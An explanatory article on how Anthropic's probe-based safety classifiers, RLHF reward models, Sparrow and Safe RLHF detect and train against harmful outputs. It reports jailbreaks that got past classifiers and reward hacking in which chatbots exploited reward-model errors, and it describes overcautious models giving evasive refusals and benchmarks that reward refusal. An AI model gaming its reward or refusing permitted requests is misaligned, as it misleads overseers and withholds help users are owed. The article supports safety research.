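The probe uses activations that Claude has to compute anyway, so it adds almost no computation. Anthropic estimates that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

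The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score each token. If two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, weighting every token equally would train the probe to give that paragraph a 50 percent chance of harm. The team therefore gives more weight to the tokens the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so a low score on a harmless opening adds little to the training loss. The team also averages the logits over 16 tokens during training so that a single alarming word can't trigger the probe, a problem Lek and colleagues had seen with other classifiers.

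In the team's experiments, a constitutional classifier supplied the labels for the probe, so the probe's standard of harm still comes from the written list. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as the larger external classifier, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the two worked better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes.

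*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports similar success with Google's Gemini models. Its probes outperformed language models used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

### One exchange, step by step

In Anthropic's final system, the probe watches every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, an external classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines their logits:

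final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners must never be mixed. The weights in this example are Anthropic's, but the other numbers are invented. Say the system escalates when the probe's logit is above −2 (a 12 percent chance of harm) and blocks when the final logit is above 0.

As Claude explains how bleach can release chlorine, the probe's logit rises to −1, or 27 percent. That is above −2, so the external classifier reads the exchange. It returns −5, which is less than 1 percent:

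final logit = 0.55 × (−1) + 0.45 × (−5) = −2.80

This is about 6 percent, so Claude finishes its answer. A system that refused everything above the probe's threshold would have cut off a safety warning. If the classifier had returned +3 instead, the final logit would have been 0.80, or 69 percent, and the system would have stopped the answer. A question about pasta would probably never reach the classifier.

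Averaging logits gives a very confident prediction more influence than averaging probabilities would. With the same weights, averaging the probabilities of 27 percent and 0.7 percent directly would give 15 percent, while averaging their logits gives 6 percent.

### Better results, from small numbers

The 2026 paper compares four systems. "Last generation" is a newer implementation of the 2025 design. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

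| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Last generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

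The compute column compares each system with the previous generation of classifiers, not with the compute needed to run Claude. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, the final system would add roughly 1 percent to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The reduction in compute is the most convincing improvement in the table.

The security improvement is less certain because red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities. The exchange classifier had two in 226,000 queries, compared with about four expected at the last generation's rate, and that difference could easily be luck. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which is less than half the old rate and somewhat better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps. But the table gives little reason to think that the final system is harder to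 break than the cascade. It had one vulnerability, and at the cascade's rate it would have had between one and two. The tests also differed because the systems guarded different versions of Claude, and for the last two, the team changed the rewards and replaced half of the questions.

The final system also refused more often than the exchange classifier and the cascade. Its 0.05 percent refusal rate was measured over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on December 1, 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of that traffic, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges were refused. The 0.05 percent includes any correct refusals, so it is not quite a false positive rate.

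Anthropic calls this an 87 percent drop from the original classifiers, which compares 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper. Compared with the 0.073 percent for the last generation in the table, the drop is about 32 percent. The two older numbers differ because they come from different systems and different measurements:

| | 0.38% | 0.073% |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Extra refusals compared with Claude alone | Share of production queries refused by the system |
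| Data | Random sample of 5,000 conversations | First week of traffic after deployment |
| Classifier constitution | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Limit used to set the thresholds | Up to 0.5 points more refusals on longer WildChat conversations, with looser limits on the other two sets | 0.1% refused on WildChat |

The 0.38 percent figure is also a rough estimate, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant. The choice of constitution can greatly affect the false positive rate. For the improved classifiers in the 2025 paper, the rate was about 1.74 percent on Claude.ai traffic when they used the broader constitution from the reward programme.

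### Limits of the evidence

All of these tests cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A low refusal rate is easier to achieve in this area because few ordinary conversations touch on nerve agents or enriched uranium. Llama Guard has to classify hate speech, self-harm and defamation, which come up much more often in harmless conversations and have vaguer boundaries. The 0.05 percent refusal rate therefore doesn't establish that a constitutional classifier for all those harms would refuse as little.

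Anthropic also evaluated its own product. It wrote the constitution, chose the questions, paid the red-teamers and used language models to grade the answers. In the 2025 programme, some participants scored well with very long answers that contained little useful detail, and the graders sometimes had trouble distinguishing general knowledge from practical help. Anthropic published the 2026 paper at a peer-reviewed conference, but reviewers don't normally repeat tests that involve hundreds of thousands of attacks.

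The reward programme missed important weaknesses too. None of its participants found an attack on the cascade that drew answers to every question as detailed as an unguarded model's. But in a footnote, Anthropic says that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper reports no universal jailbreak for the final system, but that is limited reassurance given that the programme missed the ones for the cascade.

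Outside testing suggests that safeguards are getting harder to break but remain breakable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the safeguards of several developers, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also reports that, of two models released six months apart, the later one took 40 times as long to jailbreak for biological misuse.

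A classifier can also fail because of the software around it. During the 2025 reward programme, a bug let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response. A larger gap became public in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic had left its bioweapon classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Better detection would not have helped, because nothing was checking those exchanges.

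Some evidence also comes from real use. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes a May 2026 request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked the request. In another case, the classifiers kept a bird flu researcher from using the company's more capable models, and the researcher continued with weaker ones. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that newer models such as Claude Fable 5 restrict a wide range of biology questions.

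Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in these cases meant harm, and such research can also help develop vaccines. Blocking a request on one chatbot may achieve little. The chikungunya request came through another company's platform, which automatically sent prompts to models with looser safeguards when Claude rejected them.

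## How does a model learn to avoid harm from preference comparisons?

Anthropic trained a chatbot to avoid harm with hardly any written definition of harm, nearly three years before it published its constitutional classifiers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment. The researchers deliberately left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined, and mostly let the people who compared the chatbot's answers decide what both words meant. OpenAI had recently used preference comparisons to train its InstructGPT models, but that work didn't include training for harmlessness.

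### What the raters did

The raters were crowdworkers, most of them in the United States, whom Anthropic found through online job marketplaces. A rater typed a message to a chatbot, saw two responses and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

The task had two versions, and the team kept their data separate. In the helpfulness version, raters asked the chatbot for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness version, they acted as red-teamers, trying to get the chatbot to use abusive language or help with something like a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* response. In training, the other response counted as the better one.

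The team asked raters to choose the worse response because it wanted to see how badly its models could behave, and these choices let raters push a conversation further in a bad direction. In early trials, some raters had also found it confusing to provoke harm while choosing the least harmful response, and made mistakes.

Raters could also show how strongly they preferred a response. The team threw out the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a moderately worse response counted the same as a far worse one.

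The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds, with better chatbots, added 74,000 about helpfulness but only 2,000 about harmlessness. So almost everything the system learned about harm came from comparing the answers of an early model that had not been through RLHF.

### From choices to scores

The team used the comparisons to train reward models of seven sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects a reward model's scores to the raters' choices:

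P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Here σ is the logistic function, which also turns a probe's output into a probability. If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a 0.82 probability that the rater chose A. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5.

Training compares these predictions with the raters' choices. The penalty for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.20 if the rater picked A and 1.70 if the rater picked B. When the rater picked B, training changes the weights more, raising B's score relative to A's.

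Since the scores predict probabilities, researchers can check their calibration. Among pairs whose scores differ by 1.5, raters should pick the higher-scoring answer about 82 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated. Those trained on both kinds of comparison were slightly under-confident, meaning that raters picked the higher-scoring answer a little more often than the scores predicted.

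Reward models trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other kind, so they must have learned to favor the answers that people rejected there. For example, the answer most useful to a bank robber is usually also the most harmful.

Large reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons did well on both. Bai and colleagues suggest that these models may first classify the request as one kind or the other, then score the answer accordingly. If so, preference training produced something like a classifier of harmful requests inside the reward model, without a written list of harms.

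### The missing zero point

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model's scores have no zero point that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Adding 10 to both scores in the example makes them 12.0 and 10.5, but the difference is still 1.5 and the probability is still 0.82. The training penalty depends only on that difference, so more comparisons can't determine which set of scores is right.

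Two good answers about household cleaners could therefore get the same scores, say 2.0 and 0.5, as two recipes for a nerve agent, if the higher-scoring recipe leaves out a step.

Scores also can't strictly be compared across prompts. Each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the score of every answer about cleaners and subtracting 5 from the score of every answer about pasta wouldn't change any prediction. The comparisons therefore don't establish that a cleaners answer with a score of 3 is better than a pasta answer with a score of 1.

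The scores are less arbitrary in practice, because a single network scores every prompt and what it learns from one carries over to others. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on an outside collection of chatbot replies that people had labelled harmful or not harmful, and the harmful replies scored significantly lower on average. But this difference in averages doesn't provide a cut-off between harmful and harmless replies, and the team had to add an offset to each reward model's scores before comparing different models.

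A developer who wants a cut-off between safe and unsafe answers can also label each answer as one or the other, as Safe RLHF does. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that the comparisons can still outweigh the labels. Five answers to one prompt have five labels but ten possible pairs, and each pair pushes the less safe answer's score towards the unsafe end, even when both answers are harmless. They propose a rival method trained only on labels, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic is correct.

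### Training the chatbot on the score

Once it had a reward model, Anthropic's team collected 137,000 prompts from the comparisons and had a language model write another 369,000. It then used these prompts for RLHF, with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. The reward was the reward model's score minus a small penalty for changing the chatbot too much:

reward = score − λ × KL

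KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from where they were before training. A KL of 10 means, roughly, that a typical answer is now 22,000 times as likely as it was then. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001 and usually saw a KL below 100, so the penalty, λ times the KL, was usually less than 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.1 raises the chance that a rater prefers an answer only from 50 to 52.5 percent. The team thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

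When crowdworkers then compared the finished chatbots, they found it far easier to provoke harmful answers from those trained only for helpfulness than from those trained on both kinds of comparison. The chatbots trained on both were still very helpful. After this training, the two largest chatbots did as well as before or better on most tests of general ability, while smaller ones did worse.

One weakness of this procedure is that it maximises the average score. Suppose a change in style raises most answers' scores by 0.05 but lowers one in a thousand by 10 points. The average still rises by about 0.04, so training favours the change. Bai and colleagues say there was no good reason to use the raw score as the reward, and expected that penalising bad behaviour more heavily might improve the worst answers.

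Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains the derivation. For any reward and KL penalty, a formula gives the best possible chatbot, and rearranging it expresses the reward in terms of the chatbot's own probabilities. An answer's implied score is β × log(probability now / probability at the start), where β sets the strength of the KL penalty, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, and training can adjust the chatbot directly until its implied scores fit the raters' choices. If β is 0.5 and training makes a careful answer four times as likely and a careless one half as likely, the implied scores differ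 by 0.5 × log 8, or 1.04, which corresponds to a 74 percent chance that the rater prefers the careful answer. DPO has no zero point either, because only differences between answers matter.

### What else raises the score

Raters may have good reasons for their choices, but a comparison doesn't record them. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls preference feedback a very sparse signal for this reason. Any feature that tends to appear in the preferred answers can raise the score, whether or not raters cared about it.

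A reward model can learn to favor answers that sound knowledgeable over honest ones. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on a question about how American presidential elections work. One answer said it didn't know and suggested a web search. The other was long and fluent, but it said there are 270 electors, which is the number needed to win, not the total. The reward model scored the second answer much higher, though the test's writers considered the honest one better. Its other confident mistakes on that test were similar. Raters probably contributed, since they often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. A chatbot trained this way might well learn to sound confident when it explains which cleaners are safe to mix, even when it doesn't know.

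Length can have a similar effect. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studies DPO and related methods, smaller models rely more on simple features such as length. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found another bias unrelated to quality, in which reward models gave slightly higher scores to text written by the language model they were built from or by a closely related one.

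In safety training, refusal is the feature of an answer most likely to mislead a reward model. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons in *SAFER*, then searched one model's internal activity for patterns that differed between chosen and rejected answers. They kept 32 patterns that a language model rated as strongly related to safety. Those that were more active in chosen answers typically corresponded to safe behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request. The reward model should reward such refusals, but if refusals appear mostly among the preferred answers in the training data, the wording of a refusal can also raise the score of an answer to a harmless question. Raters can make this worse, because crowdworkers often reward evasive answers to unethical requests, as Anthropic acknowledges.

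Single words can also affect how a model scores a reply. Pandit and colleagues tested a cost model trained partly on comparisons. A novelist asked how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the chatbot replied that it takes a lockpick, so the character should call a locksmith or wait. The cost model scored this reply 0.80, on the unsafe side, presumably because of the subject. Pandit and colleagues chose the example to show the strengths of their own classifier, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. But it resembles the errors that safety classifiers make when they react to a suspicious phrase, and it suggests that learning from comparisons doesn't prevent them.

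### Optimising too hard

These flaws matter because reinforcement learning pushes the model toward whatever raises the reward model's score, including answers that the reward model scores highly by mistake. They might matter little if developers only used the reward model to score ordinary answers.

Early in Anthropic's project, many of the chatbots gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues found that, during training, answers to red-team prompts scored near the top of the range in the harmlessness comparisons, or beyond most of it, while helpfulness scores were still in the normal range. They concluded that they had trained the chatbots too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

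The model's evasiveness probably came from how the team had collected the data. A reply like "I can't answer that" is enough for a very good harmlessness score and is much easier to learn than a useful answer. A better reply to a dangerous request might explain the danger and try to talk the person out of it. The team called a chatbot that could do this a "hostage negotiator". But raters had always picked the more harmful answer and continued the conversation from there, so the data contained few good replies beyond the first turn. Using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly solved the problem. For future work, the team recommended asking raters to choose the best response instead.

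This is a case of over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the point at which raising the measured reward lowers the true one. It is difficult to study with people because each new measurement requires more of their judgements. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) therefore used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The researchers trained other reward models on its choices, optimised chatbots against those, and checked the results with the gold model. As the chatbot moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve had this form:

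gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.5. The gold score is 1.00 when d is 1, peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7, and falls to 0.98 when d is 5. When d is about 7.4, the score is back to zero, so the chatbot is no better than before training. A developer who looks only at the trained reward model's score may not notice the decline.

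DPO is still prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* left this question open, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the curve describing overoptimization with separate reward models also fitted DPO-style methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

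Bai and colleagues found signs of the same problem with real human data. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of the two to train the chatbot. The two reward models gave similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the chatbot was exploiting errors specific to that model. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. The test could miss errors that both reward models shared, such as those caused by raters making the same mistakes in both halves.

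A stronger KL penalty keeps the chatbot closer to its starting point. In the gold-model experiments, it did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from that point, so stopping training earlier would have worked as well.

Anthropic had more success with fresh comparisons. About once a week, it had raters compare answers from its latest chatbots, retrained the reward model with the new data and trained new chatbots. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred the chatbot trained on a mixture of old and new comparisons. But the weekly rounds collected comparisons only about helpfulness, so they don't show how well fresh comparisons work for avoiding harm.

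### How well do reward models judge safety?

Benchmarks for reward models use comparisons with an agreed right answer. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark, pairs each right answer with a wrong one. *RewardBench 2* makes this harder by including three wrong answers, so random guessing scores 25 percent instead of 50.

On its 450 safety prompts, the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list scored between 88 and 97 percent. The same models scored only 35 to 66 percent at recognising which answer had followed a precise instruction, such as avoiding a certain letter. These are four of them:

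| Model | Safety | Precise instructions | Average over all six subjects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 66.3 | 84.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 96.9 | 37.5 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 61.9 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 89.5 | 41.9 | 76.5 |

The first two are reward models. Gemini and Claude are general chatbots that Malik and colleagues asked to judge the answers. Their safety scores may be too low, because their providers' filters may have blocked some prompts.

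The high safety scores are less impressive than they look, because a reward model that always scored refusals highest would get 100 percent. Every safety item has four answers, and the correct one is always the only one that refuses at least part of the request. For a prompt that asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, the correct answer is a refusal that cites the risk of infection. Some raters would surely prefer an answer that helped and explained how to keep the equipment sterile. Malik and colleagues left out several categories in which people disagree about what a chatbot should do, but that also makes the remaining items easier.

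The first RewardBench was more balanced. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), it included both requests a chatbot should refuse and requests it should answer. Two small reward models trained by Shi and colleagues scored 92 and 95 percent on its safety items. A newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), drops any safety item with a standard refusal among its answers, so it tests whether reward models can distinguish between answers that engage with the request. *RewardBench 2* mostly doesn't test this. Researchers still use the older test, for instance in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026).

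The choice of comparisons also affects the result. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter language model on two public collections of comparisons, separately and together. It scored 81.1 percent on safety after training on one, 88.0 percent after the other, and 89.8 percent after both.

A reward model with a good benchmark score doesn't necessarily produce a good chatbot. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models for reinforcement learning and tested the resulting chatbots on nine tasks. The reward model with the best benchmark score, 72.9, raised the chatbot's average only from 54.1 to 54.5. Another scored 55.6 on the benchmark but raised the average to 60.7. The main difference was that only the second reward model came from the same language model as the chatbot. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* had already found that, among the best reward models,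 higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to go with worse results after training.

### What comparisons add to a list

Bai and colleagues give a reason to use human feedback instead of written rules, despite these problems. They argue that feedback is most useful when people have complex intuitions that they can easily express by choosing between responses but would struggle to write down as rules.

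Suppose a user writes, "I was cleaning the bathroom with two sprays and now I feel dizzy. What did I mix?" One answer starts with two paragraphs of chemistry. Another first tells the user to get out into fresh air and call for help if they have trouble breathing, then asks which products they used. Most people would choose the second. A list of prohibited content is little help here, because neither answer contains anything prohibited and they differ in what comes first. Someone could write a rule for this case, but context changes what a careful answer looks like in countless others.

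Comparisons can also capture degrees of harm among answers that a classifier would label "safe". On a separate test, Bai and colleagues' reward model chose the more helpful, honest or harmless answer 86 percent of the time, compared with an average of 75 percent for people in another study. It had evidently learned more than a few crude signs of harm, despite its tendency to make confident errors.

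Perhaps the biggest advantage of training on comparisons is that it changes what the chatbot writes. A classifier can block a dangerous answer, but a user who asks about their dizzy spell then gets no answer. A chatbot trained on good comparisons can put the urgent advice first and leave out dangerous details.

The 2022 experiment only partly supports this argument. Training on comparisons made Anthropic's chatbots much less harmful in conversations with crowdworkers, but they learned little from the harmlessness data about how to answer dangerous requests well. Harmlessness training was also much less effective against determined attackers when Anthropic later tested it with prompts from its reward programme.

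## Can a verdict serve as a reward, and a preference score as a verdict?

A safety classifier and a reward model both take an answer as input and output a number, but neither number works well in place of the other without changes.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward that separates better answers to a prompt from worse ones. Suppose a chatbot in training writes eight dangerous answers to a question about cleaning products, and a classifier gives them probabilities of being safe between 0.001 and 0.01. One answer may leave out the worst detail, but its reward is hardly any higher, so the chatbot learns little about which answer is better. Jiang and colleagues point out that classifiers' probabilities often bunch near 0 and 1 like this. Classifiers that reason before giving a verdict can have the opposite problem, with probabilities so similar that the reward barely varies between answers.

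A developer can spread out a classifier's probabilities by converting them to logits, which turns 0.001 and 0.01 into −6.9 and −4.6. But the bigger gap may not mean much, because the classifier was trained on labels of "safe" and "unsafe", which don't show which of two unsafe answers is worse.

Preference scores can rank two unsafe answers, but they have no cut-off between safe and unsafe. Since 2022, researchers have built several systems meant to provide both a ranking and a cut-off. These systems differ in how much of the safety standard is written down.

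### Sparrow: one model for rules, another for preferences

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web for evidence. The researchers wrote 23 short rules for it, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening," then collected two kinds of judgement. In one task, raters picked the best of several responses. In the other, a rater saw a single rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and reported whether it had.

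The team trained a separate model on each kind of judgement. The preference model scored responses. The rule model took a conversation and one rule as input, and estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken that rule. The rules were written down, but the rule model learned where each one applied from raters' verdicts. The preference model learned what else made an answer good.

The two outputs had different ranges, so the team couldn't add them directly. During reinforcement learning, it measured each output in standard deviations from its recent average, then added the results. This put them on a common scale, but it also made the verdict on rules depend on how recent answers had scored. Suppose an answer has a 0.95 probability of following the rules. If recent answers averaged 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.01, it scores −3. If they averaged 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.10,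 the same answer scores +1.5.

Sparrow could also use best-of-N sampling at run time, choosing among eight answers by a combined score:

score = e^p / (e^p + e^average) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Here p is the answer's preference score, "average" is the mean preference score on validation data, and each r is the probability that the answer follows one of the n rules. The first part measures the preference score against that average, so an average answer gets 0.50 and one that scores a point higher gets 0.73.

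The second part penalizes a broken rule less than it appears to, so a higher preference score can outweigh the penalty. If an answer has a probability of 1 of following each of 22 rules and a probability of 0.01 of following one more, the result is still 0.82. With a preference score one point above average, that answer would get 0.60 overall and beat an average answer that breaks no rules.

Glaese and colleagues found that training on preferences alone produced answers that people preferred more often but increased rule violations. The version that added the rule model and more adversarial prompts had the lowest violation rate of those they compared. People who tried to make the finished Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8 percent of conversations.

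Sparrow didn't improve on some rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. The team had collected less data on these rules, partly to protect raters from distressing material. It also suspected that many of the people comparing answers had never worked on the rules task, and so may have unknowingly preferred answers that broke the rules. If so, the preference model was rewarding some answers that the rule model penalised.

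### Constitutional AI: written principles, learned scores

Anthropic used written text differently in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022). A language model first criticised and revised its own answers according to a short list of principles, and the team trained it on the revisions. Then a language model compared pairs of answers using a principle such as choosing the less harmful one. Crowdworkers had done this job in Anthropic's earlier experiment, and they still compared answers for helpfulness.

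The reward model learns only from the comparisons and never receives the written principles, so its scores still have no zero point.

The language model was overconfident here too. When it reasoned step by step before choosing, it usually gave its choice a probability close to 100 percent. Anthropic got better results by limiting these probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99 percent preference corresponds to a score difference of 4.6, and a 60 percent preference to only 0.4. The limit stopped the reward model from learning extreme differences that the comparisons didn't justify.

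### Safe RLHF: a zero point for harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) gave preference scores a cut-off by also asking crowdworkers to label each answer safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 written categories of harm. The crowdworkers then ranked the answers twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness.

The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together trained a cost model, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. If A is the more harmful of two answers, the cost model's training loss is:

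loss = −log σ(C_A − C_B) − log σ(s_A × C_A) − log σ(s_B × C_B)

C is an answer's cost, and s is +1 if crowdworkers labelled the answer harmful and −1 if they labelled it harmless. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

Labeling answers as harmful or harmless sets the zero point of the cost scale, which comparisons alone do not. Suppose answer A tells a user to mix bleach with ammonia and has a cost of 1.5, while answer B warns against it and has a cost of −0.5. The comparison term is 0.13 and the label terms are 0.20 for A and 0.47 for B, so the loss is 0.80. Adding 10 to both costs leaves the comparison term unchanged, but B is harmless and now has a cost of 9.5, so its label term rises to 9.50 and the total loss to 9.63.

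Dai and colleagues explain this with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Labeling an answer "harmful" or "harmless" then amounts to judging it worse or better than the imaginary one, so a verdict is a preference comparison in which one of the two answers is always the same.

The cost model let the team treat safety as a constraint. Ideally, the chatbot would maximise its reward while every answer had a cost of zero or less. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible answer, the team used averages:

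maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

R is the helpfulness reward, E means the average over prompts and answers, and d sets how strict the constraint is. The team set d to 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the next two, which required an average cost of −3 or lower in those later rounds. The average can satisfy the constraint even when individual answers fail. For example, nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +10 average −3.5.

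To enforce the constraint, the team trained the chatbot on this objective:

min over the chatbot, max over λ ≥ 0: −E[R] + λ × (E[C] + d)

The multiplier λ sets how heavily training penalizes harm. It rises while the chatbot violates the constraint and falls once the chatbot satisfies it, so training can focus on helpfulness again when answers are safe enough. The team also tried seven fixed values between 0.01 and 100. Very low values sacrificed safety for helpfulness, very high values did the reverse, and even the middle values gave worse results than an adjustable multiplier, according to GPT-4's judgements.

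After three rounds, crowdworkers labelled 2.45 percent of the chatbot's test answers harmful, down from 53.08 percent at the start, and they also found the answers more helpful. The constraint doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the team also added new red-team prompts after the first round.

A cost model trained on data from all three rounds gave 85.8 percent of test answers a score on the correct side of zero, and it identified the more harmful of two answers 70.4 percent of the time. The second figure is lower partly because the comparisons were hard. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety only 66.5 percent of the time. When the team asked them for a single overall preference, agreement fell to 61.7 percent, which is a good reason to ask about helpfulness and harm separately.

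The team also tested whether a safety classifier could replace the cost model. Using the classifier's logits as the cost was much less effective at making the chatbot harmless. This result fits the idea that training needs information about which of two unsafe answers is worse.

Later researchers have tried to strengthen the constraint or make it easier to apply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained chatbot meets its constraint, and replaces the constraint on the average with one that the chatbot must meet with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the chatbot writes.

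### Do the comparisons overwhelm the labels?

Pandit and colleagues object that comparisons can outweigh labels and push a safe answer's cost above zero. The objection depends on their relative numbers, since k answers to a prompt give k(k−1)/2 comparisons but only k labels. Six answers, the most that Dai and colleagues collected per prompt, give 15 comparisons and six labels.

But the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes the labels of both answers in every comparison, so this count doesn't apply to it. Six answers contribute 15 comparison terms and 30 label terms, and the ratio is two to one for any number of answers.

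This changes the outcome of Pandit and colleagues' own example. They imagine two safe answers, one with a cost fixed at −0.9 and the other slightly less safe. With five answers, they count ten comparisons that push the second answer's cost up and only five label terms that push it down. The cost settles at about 0.1, which is on the unsafe side. In the published loss, ten comparisons would bring ten copies of the second answer's label. The two forces then balance when:

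σ(C) = σ(−0.9 − C), so C = −0.45

The second answer is now clearly on the safe side of zero. The same holds for other numbers. At a cost of zero, each copy of the label pushes the cost down with a force of 0.5, while a comparison with an answer whose cost is below zero pushes it up with a force of less than 0.5. If training can adjust each score freely, a safe answer can end up above zero only if raters ranked it more harmful than an answer they labelled unsafe.

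A second example in the paper also has an error. It gives a safe answer a cost of −0.92 and an unsafe one a cost of 2.61, which is the right order, and reports that Safe RLHF's loss is still 12.2. But it puts the safe answer where the formula expects the more harmful one. Swapping the two gives a loss of about 0.44.

Safe RLHF's cost model can still be wrong about many safe answers, because a real model has to score all of them with the same weights. When Pandit and colleagues had it judge 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF chatbot, it called only 94 safe. Their own classifier called 786 safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of those. The cost model must have rejected at least 620 answers that experts considered safe. It also did very badly on XSTest, a public set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words. This is better evidence for Pandit and colleagues' other criticism,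 that the cost model reacts to keywords, than for their argument about the number of comparisons.

Pandit and colleagues replaced the cost model with a classifier trained only on labels, using 2,500 examples. Its estimated probability of harm, between 0 and 1, serves as the cost. They also replaced the adjustable price with a fixed penalty:

maximise E[R] − λ × max(E[C] − d, 0)

In this formula, d is the highest average cost allowed. When the average cost is below d, the penalty is zero, so the reward model's score alone determines which answers are better. Human judges compared the resulting chatbot with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts. With ties counted as half a win, the new chatbot won 59 percent of the comparisons for harmlessness and 54 percent for helpfulness.

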